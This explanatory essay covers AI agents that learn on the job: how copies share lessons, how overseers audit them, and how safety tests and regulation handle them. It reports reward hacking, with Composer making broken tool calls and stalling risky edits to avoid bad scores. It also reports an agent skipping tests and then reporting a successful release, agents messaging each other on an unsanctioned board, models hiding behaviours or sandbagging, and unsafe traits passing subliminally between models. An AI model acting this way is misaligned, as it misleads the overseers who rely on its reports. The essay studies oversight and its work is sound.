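Most of what an agent learns at work isn't private, and a company would like every copy of its agent to know it. Human workers can pass on only what they can explain or show. Copies of a model start from identical weights, so a weight update that works for one works for all. Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that once AI systems learn on the job, their copies could combine what they learn, and one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought such a model might soon become a superintelligence without better algorithms.

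Pooling experience helps most with rare events. Suppose each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing a certain kind of failed release in a given week. The chance that at least one copy sees it is $1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$ with a thousand copies and almost 100% with ten thousand, so another ten thousand would add hardly anything. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects such diminishing returns and doubts that the millionth consultant agent would see something important that the others had missed. He also thinks people underrate how much of a job depends on how a particular company works, and other companies' experience doesn't help with that part.

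Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay that the rapid improvement Patel imagined might not happen if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computation. But he expected developers to spend heavily on learning, because something learned once can be deployed many times.

### Retraining on pooled logs

Copies can share experience in four ways. In the first, the company collects trajectories from every copy, trains one set of weights on them using the pipeline described earlier, tests the result and replaces the old model with it. Patel credits Beren Millidge with a version in which specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind model". A commenter on Patel's June essay, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, described a cruder version in which the developer trains the model further on new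 data every week and later every day.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests daily. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

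$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying quiet whenever $p$ is below 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which gave users a new model every few months.

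The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the same approach for Composer, the company's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a reported comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

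Those gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches to show any progress. The method therefore spreads habits that matter to many users, but it would not pass on a staging address discovered in a single session. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would narrow the pool of users each version learns from.

### A store that every copy reads

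When copies share a store, one copy can write an entry and any other copy can find it in its next search. The lesson can spread within minutes, but it reaches only the copies whose searches return it. An editor can delete the entry, but sessions that have already read it keep the text in their context until they end.

Copies can also overwrite one another's changes. If two copies read the same release guide and each adds a line and saves the file, the second save erases the first copy's line unless the store checks that the file hasn't changed since the second copy read it.

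Anthropic's Dreaming feature works on a store of this kind, and it found a pattern across several agents' sessions that none of them could have seen alone. A team's memory can also be stored in weights. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram say they train adapters for each team on its documents and interactions. They were describing their own product to an investor, so the interview shows that the idea is being sold but not how well it works.

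Patel doubts that written notes can pass on real skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending that student away at the first mistake, and handing written advice to the next. No student would learn to play this way, however good the advice became. But the students in his example are beginners, while a new copy of a model starts with everything its developer trained into it.

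### Messages between running copies

A copy can also send text directly to another copy, for instance when several copies split a large task. The program adds the message to the receiver's context, and the receiver can act on it at its next call, seconds later. The lesson is lost when the receiver's session ends unless the receiver saves it.

Messages can spread much further than the sender intended. If every copy that receives a lesson passes it to two that haven't heard it, 1,024 copies receive it in the tenth round. The company can stop this by closing the channel, if it knows which one the copies are using. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board the month before.

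### Merging separate updates

In the last route each copy, or each customer's server, trains its own adapter $\Delta_i$ on its own experience. A central program then combines the $N$ adapters, most simply by averaging:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i.$$

If each copy trains an adapter on its own logs and the adapters are then averaged, the raw logs never leave the place that produced them, which makes this method attractive for confidential work. But if only one of fifty copies has learned a new release step, averaging shrinks its change to a fiftieth. Adding the adapters together at full strength avoids the shrinking but makes them interfere with one another, as they did in Derehag's experiment.

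| Route | Delay | Who receives the lesson | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on pooled logs | Hours at Cursor, often months elsewhere | Every user of the new version | The company that trains the model, by blocking the release or restoring the old version |
| Shared store | Minutes | Copies whose searches return the entry | Anyone who may edit the store |
| Messages | Seconds | Copies on the channel, and those they tell | Whoever controls the channel |
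| Merged updates | One round of training and merging | Every copy that loads the merged weights | Whoever does the merging, if the separate adapters still exist |

### Whose experience helps whom

Wu and colleagues gave the phone agent Qwen3-VL-8B procedures from several models, either as notes or through training. The 7.5-point loss with procedures from another model family comes from this test. The table shows the change in Qwen's success on new tasks, in percentage points. The second column shows how often Qwen would have acted differently, in the same state, from the model that produced the procedures.

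| Who produced the procedures | Different action | As notes | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same family (4B) | 16% | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B itself | 16% | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Larger model of the same family (32B) | 16% | +4.8 | −1.4 |
| GUI-Owl-8B, from another family | 46% | +3.6 | −7.5 |

The strongest model's notes helped most, and training helped only with Qwen's own experience.

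Wu and colleagues explain this with two measurements, taken over 15 pairs of models and 16 families of tasks. The information gap is the share of tasks that the producer can solve and the reader cannot. The gain from notes was 0.2 points in the sixth of cases with the smallest information gap and 11.3 points in the sixth with the largest. The policy gap is the rate of disagreement in the table's second column. As it grew, the effect of training went from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 5.7. Notes avoid that loss because the reader still chooses its own actions.

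When the researchers retrained the GUI-Owl producer on Qwen's own successes, the disagreement fell from 46% to 17%. Training Qwen on the producer's procedures then lowered Qwen's performance by 2.0 points instead of 7.5.

Copies of one model should disagree only by chance, so their pooled logs are the most favourable data for training. Even then, the gain may come mostly from practice. Qwen improved by 0.6 points when trained only on its own successful attempts, compared with 0.9 points when trained on all its procedures. Pooled logs also become less favourable once the copies diverge, for example because each has trained its own adapter.

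Other results on shared libraries are mixed. Wu and colleagues cite work in which a common store of trajectories helped both stronger and weaker models, and work in which tools built by one model helped only weaker models. In the *Continual-ARC* benchmark, GLM's notes did not measurably help Qwen without detailed instructions. A rule-based program wrote the phone notes in a fixed format, and they appeared when the screen matched, which probably made them easier for another model to use.

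### Moving to a new base model

Replacing an agent's model is a special case of sharing, in which the old model produces the experience and the new one uses it. When Wu and colleagues moved from the 8B Qwen model to the 32B one, the old model's notes still raised success by 3.2 points, but training the new model on the old one's procedures lowered it by 1.4 points. This supports Letta's argument for notes, and it means a company's old training data may work less well after a change of model.

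A company can still get the benefit of practice by having the new model attempt the old tasks and training it on the successful attempts. In all five models Wu and colleagues tested this way, scores came within 1.1 points of those from training on the model's full set of procedures. This method needs a record of the tasks and a way to check the results, so the company should keep both. An archive of finished trajectories would be less useful.

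### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on another copy's output can also pass on traits that nobody can find in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

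Starting from the same weights seems to matter a great deal, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$ for some small change $\Delta$, and the student starts at $\theta_0$. On an input $x$, write $J$ for the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

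$$\eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \cdot \big(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the topic of $x$. This guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its matrix $J$ is different.

In experiments, preferences have transferred weakly or not at all between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than when the student and teacher shared a base model. With small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model ended up with a stronger preference than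 any untreated student, and the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the base models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, those figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when its instructions at test time matched those used in training, but only to 12.9% when the instructions were missing. The effect depended on the adapter's rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did obtain the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

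For agents, the most worrying result comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, had it do tasks such as reading files and writing reports, and discarded every trajectory containing a word like "remove" or "purge". They then trained a student with the same base model on the remaining trajectories. On tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Results from three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, and part of the rise comes from the training format, which can make a student more destructive even when its teacher has no such bias. The filter also kept only 64 to 245 of the 400 trajectories per run, and this selection may have left a pattern that nobody would notice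 in any single trajectory.

A trait can pass to a student model even when the student trains only on its own output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student picked up the preference in 17 of 48 experiments. The shifts were small, and the study found none when the judge came from another model family.

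When a company pools logs, the usual remedy for a bad lesson is less reliable because the copies share a base model. If one copy has an adapter that makes it careless about tests, deleting every log that mentions tests might not stop the carelessness from spreading. Excluding everything that copy produced is safer. The company might also examine the adapter before merging it, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from an adapter's weights without the training data.

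### What sharing costs

Sharing spreads mistakes as easily as discoveries. If each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance per week of writing down a harmful false lesson, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of producing at least one that week. If the copies share their lessons, it may mislead all of them instead of only the copy that wrote it.

When a model is retrained, a flaw in the reward affects everyone who uses the next version. Cursor's retraining pipeline discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second problem through monitoring, and corrected the reward in both cases.

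Sharing also makes copies fail together, which weakens any check of one copy by another. Suppose each of two copies misses a faulty release 10% of the time. If $p$ is that rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

If two copies each miss 10% of faulty releases, both miss the same release 1% of the time if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same releases. Copies of one model already resemble each other, and a shared note that the test folder doesn't matter would push $\rho$ towards 1 for any fault those tests would have caught.

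Local knowledge can also spread to places where it is false. Suppose 70% of the pooled logs come from teams that back up the database before step three, 30% come from teams that back it up afterwards, and the context doesn't show which kind of team the model is working with. If the model backs up first with probability $p$, its training loss is $-(0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p))$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. After training, the model would get the order wrong 30% of the time for the majority and 70% of the time for the minority. *Model Zoo*, a paper on continual learning, argues more generally that training on several tasks together can improve or worsen results on one of them, depending on whether the tasks compete.

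Random notes from other apps lowered the phone agents' success by about 1.6 points. An entry that looks relevant but is true only for a neighboring project or team does more damage because it is harder for the agent to ignore, so each shared entry needs a label naming the project or team it applies to.

The company can limit all of these problems by giving a new lesson to some copies first. This matters most for lessons like the one about the test folder. If a tenth of the copies don't yet have that lesson and keep running the tests, any bug the tests catch will appear in those copies' logs and contradict the lesson.

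## What an overseer can see and check

Giving a new lesson to only some copies helps only if someone compares their logs with the rest. That person is the agent's overseer, who might be an engineer at the company or an outside auditor, usually with monitoring software. An overseer of an agent that learns has four questions to answer:

- What has the agent learned?
- Which run, user or document did the lesson come from?
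- Does the agent act on what it learned?
- Do the safety tests that it passed before learning still apply?

### Reading the notes

If the experience is text, the overseer can open the store and search it. Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest for provenance records, permissions and deletion logs, and they rate memory inside the model weakest for auditing. In the coding agent's store, a search for "tests" finds the false lesson, and the version history shows that session nine created it.

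A person needs about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, so a language model will do most of the reading when a store is large. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts this as an advantage of text memory, because a monitor that already watches the agent's reasoning and actions could also see what the agent knows. But monitors make mistakes. Suppose a store has 2,000 notes, five of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful notes and 2% of harmless ones. A person then has about 44 notes to check instead of 2,000, but the chance that all five harmful ones are among them is only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$.

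Wording can also mislead a reader. "The quick checks are enough for small releases" sounds like sensible advice, and it contains neither "skip" nor the folder's name. If one note records that the full tests take an hour and another that Friday releases must finish in thirty minutes, an agent could decide to skip the tests, although both notes are true and neither mentions skipping them.

A note that has disappeared is even harder to notice. In an example from Du, an instruction never to call the production database directly is lost after a week of repeated summarising. The overseer could guard against this with a short list of rules that every summary must contain.

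An overseer can read the store accurately and still not know what the agent will do. In the phone experiments by Wu and colleagues, removing a note often didn't change the agent's next action, especially after training.

### Deleting a note and replaying the step

To find out whether a note matters, the overseer can remove it and let the model choose again. Let $m$ be the note, $c$ everything else in the context at that step, and $a$ the action in question, such as starting a release without the test folder. The effect of the note is

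$$E(m) = p_\theta(a \mid c, m) - p_\theta(a \mid c).$$

The program needs a saved copy of the context for that step. The overseer runs the model on it twenty times with the note and twenty times without, and stops each run before the action takes place. If the agent skips the folder in 18 runs with the note and 3 without, the note's estimated effect is 75 percentage points. Both sets of runs must use the weights the agent had at the time, which is easy with a frozen model.

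The test can wrongly clear a harmful note in two ways. First, if the agent read the note early in the session and wrote "I will leave out that folder" in its plan, deleting only the note leaves the plan in place, so the replay has to start before the agent read the note. Second, if the release guide repeats the lesson, removing either text alone changes nothing, and the overseer might conclude that neither has any effect. Testing every combination of ten retrieved notes would take 1,023 removals, so it makes more sense to remove all ten first and narrow down the cause if the behaviour changes.

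This test also works on learned vectors, which an overseer can't read. Ordinary text enters the model as vectors from a fixed list, one for each word-fragment in the vocabulary. Training can put a memory vector anywhere in the same space, and it keeps whatever position produces the right outputs. Training doesn't favor positions near words with the same meaning, and many positions may work equally well, so the nearest words to a vector that stores the release procedure could have nothing to do with releases. Weights are hard to read for the same reason. Putting the vectors in an external store makes them easy to detach but no easier to understand.

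*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a partial exception for Cartridges, which are saved activations trained to stand in for a particular text. An overseer can at least read that text, but would have to question the model to find out how much of it the activations preserve. The vectors in a search index don't have this problem, because the store keeps the original note beside each one.

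### Comparing a model before and after training

An overseer can compare a trained model with the version before training, but can't search its weights for a lesson. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as identifying differences between two models' features or circuits, the internal patterns and computations that produce a model's behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to the tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of a program, and adds that, unlike an ordinary evaluation, it doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for. Anthropic has used it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behaviour that depends on recognising a test emerged during training.

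Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the activations $h$ in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position $j$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{trained}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\Big).$$

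Averaging cancels much of what depends on the particular text $x_n$ and leaves what training added regardless of the text. The researchers translated the averaged difference into words and added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with investment tips.

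They then gave these clues to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent without the clues, even with fifty prompts. Details were harder to identify. The agent with the clues scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

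The task was easy because each test model's training examples all shared a theme, which the model learned to keep active on any text. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary web text into the training data, no agent averaged above two out of five. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

A company that fine-tunes every week faces a conflict, because the data that replay mixes in to protect old abilities also hides what the agent has just learned.

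Other methods have similar limits. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) learns one dictionary of features for both models and looks for the features that changed. It found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten of its test models, but those models had also received narrow training. A company that can reach its model only through a provider's interface can send the same prompts to both versions and have a language model describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this approach did about as well overall as a feature-based method, though the approach shows only differences that the chosen prompts bring out.

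### Training a model to report its own changes

A company could also ask the trained model what it learned. Models answer such questions unreliably unless they are trained to, so *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an additional adapter. When the adapter is attached to a fine-tuned model, the model describes in words how fine-tuning changed it. The method did not work everywhere, and an adapter trained for one setting was essentially useless in another.

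Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a broader version in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, planting a behaviour in each, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter to make all the copies describe their planted behaviours, and tested it on models with other behaviours and other kinds of training.

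One of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An investigating agent makes ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic test in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters that people had made for their own purposes and measured how each one changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. Their self-report adapter had to classify each change as making the model safer, riskier or neither.

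| Method | What it had to find | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Broad aim of narrow training, 33 models | 91% | 39% for an agent that could only chat |
| Self-report adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Hidden behaviour, 56 AuditBench models | 59% | 53% for the next-best tool |
| Self-report adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Willingness to answer encrypted harmful requests, 9 models | 58% | None given |
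| Self-report adapter (Yoshida and colleagues) | Direction of a safety side effect, new models and new kinds of harm | 52–56% | 48–51% for always giving the commonest answer |

The last row is closest to an agent's situation, since nobody would plant a behaviour in a coding agent on purpose, and in that row the adapter hardly beat a fixed answer. It did somewhat better when its training had covered the kinds of harm in question, and was right 73% of the time on new Qwen models, against 65% for the fixed answer. A company could therefore train an adapter to report the side effects it fears most, but should expect less warning of others.

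Self-reports can also leave out the goal behind a model's habits. One of Shenoy and colleagues' models had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of its 52 trained habits but never the goal of earning a high score.

False alarms are common too. Two models had learned to hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and ten detection methods had failed to find them reliably in an earlier exercise. With the adapter, they reported sandbagging in 33% of their responses, but comparable models that did not sandbag also reported it in 15.8%. If one in twenty of a company's adapters caused sandbagging, a single such report would raise the probability from 5% to only

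$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.33}{0.05 \times 0.33 + 0.95 \times 0.158} \approx 10\%.$$

Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit than models trained on invented documents. An agent's trajectories are demonstrations, so lessons a model learns by training on them may also be harder to find.

The overseer can trace a lesson to its source only through the training logs, if the company kept them. It is also harder than with notes to test whether the agent acts on a particular lesson. The overseer can detach the adapter and replay a step, but this shows the effect of everything the adapter learned.

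### Why safety tests go out of date

The results of a safety test describe the version of the model that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains how much safety testing depends on freezing the model. Developers train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so users get the same model that was tested. If the weights keep changing during use, users get a series of models that nobody has tested.

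The article describes a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give way, even if no one attacks it. Frequent testing may also teach an assistant that learns from every interaction to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

Slow changes are easy to miss when a team compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the agent refuses 95% of dangerous requests and each weekly update lowers that rate by one percentage point. By the sample-size formula used earlier for testing costs, the team would need about 8,100 requests per version to detect one week's fall reliably. After ten weeks, it would need about 140 per version to detect the total fall by comparing the current version with the original. The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift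 from the version that passed its tests before it must be tested again, which requires this kind of comparison.

### Narrow training, broad change

Training can also suddenly change behaviour unrelated to its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought of humans. The original model gave almost none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the code alone can't have caused it.

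Later work used different training data to reproduce the finding that fine-tuning on one subject can make a model give misaligned answers on others. Six of the models that Minder and colleagues tested, built on Llama and Qwen, came from this work and were trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky investments. Harmless data can also do milder damage. Yoshida and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened a model's refusals.

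The coding agent's logs show it leaving out tests and then reporting a successful release, which resembles Betley's examples. A few such omissions among thousands of ordinary steps may well have no wider effect, but to find out, a team would need to test behaviour unrelated to the agent's work after training, as well as releases.

### Whether notes can change an agent as broadly

The Oxford article treats text memory as a separate and easier case, because the weights stay the same and an operator can delete a harmful document. The model does stay the same, but users deal with an agent that combines the model with its notes, so a test with an empty store doesn't show how the agent behaves after six months of use.

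There is little direct evidence about long-lived agents, but text in the context can change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues put narrow examples of harmful answers into the contexts of three leading models, without training them. With 64 examples, between 2% and 17% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and with 256 examples, up to 58% were. Few agents would fill a store with such examples by accident. Ordinary notes can also lead to bad decisions. In *MemDev-Bench*, coding agents with memory failed tasks they could do without it, though these were programming mistakes rather than changes of character.

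*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how an agent's notes might change its goals. An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these aims conflict. If it settles one by ranking helpfulness above honesty and saves that conclusion, later sessions will start from it instead of reconsidering the conflict. The essay also cites chat personas that have persuaded users to share "seed prompts", short texts that help other people bring up the same persona. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that misaligned values may first arise well after release and spread through a shared memory, where alignment training won't necessarily catch them. Apart from the personas, these are arguments and not measurements.

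This is hard to test for before release. A tester can fill a store with 2,000 invented notes, but real notes build on one another, as the release guide built on the false lesson. According to the essay, testers probably could not reproduce months of such history in advance. They could instead copy real stores at intervals and test the agent with them, at a higher cost. If they find a problem, the company can remove the store and return to exactly the model that passed the original tests.

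### What the rules require after a change

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act deal with learning systems, and both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would usually not be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would be. One of the provisions, Article 15, requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they reach the market to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs. This would clearly apply to an applicant-screening agent that trained on its own past decisions.

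Under Article 43, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and described in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore specify what its weekly updates may change and how far performance may move, and would need a new assessment only outside those limits. According to the Oxford article, current frameworks, including this Act, implicitly assume a clear line between development and deployment, though Article 43 makes some allowance for learning after deployment. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether adding to a file of notes counts.

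These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

AI developers have also set their own rules for when to retest their models. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced in February 2026, required a new full assessment when a model became notably more capable, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes in how the company deploys a model, as well as small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. These rules concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They bind the developer, so a company that trains its own adapter or lets its agent fill a notes file must decide for itself when to test again.

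### Easy inspection or a controlled release

*angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a companion to the essay on safety and alignment, would value any method that makes text the better place for agents to store what they learn. One advantage it gives for text is that a filter can check what the agent chose to keep. The essay hopes companies won't release agents to the public whose weights change without limit, but it expects competition and open models to push companies toward doing so. It also says the hardest research may need weight updates.

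Storing experience in weights lets a company make all its changes in one place. It can train a new version, test it, and release it only if it passes, so every user has the same tested model until the next release. Notes in an external store can change in any session. If ten thousand users have separate stores, they have ten thousand different agents, and the company could probably test only a sample of them.

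Neither advantage belongs permanently to one place. Test-time training changes the weights during use, so there is no release before which anyone could test them. A company can also queue new notes, test the agent with the whole batch each week and release the batch if the agent passes. The text then gets the same check as weights that are tested before release. The staging address that the agent found on Monday would not reach later sessions until the following week, unless the company releases simple facts immediately and queues only notes that tell the agent what to do.
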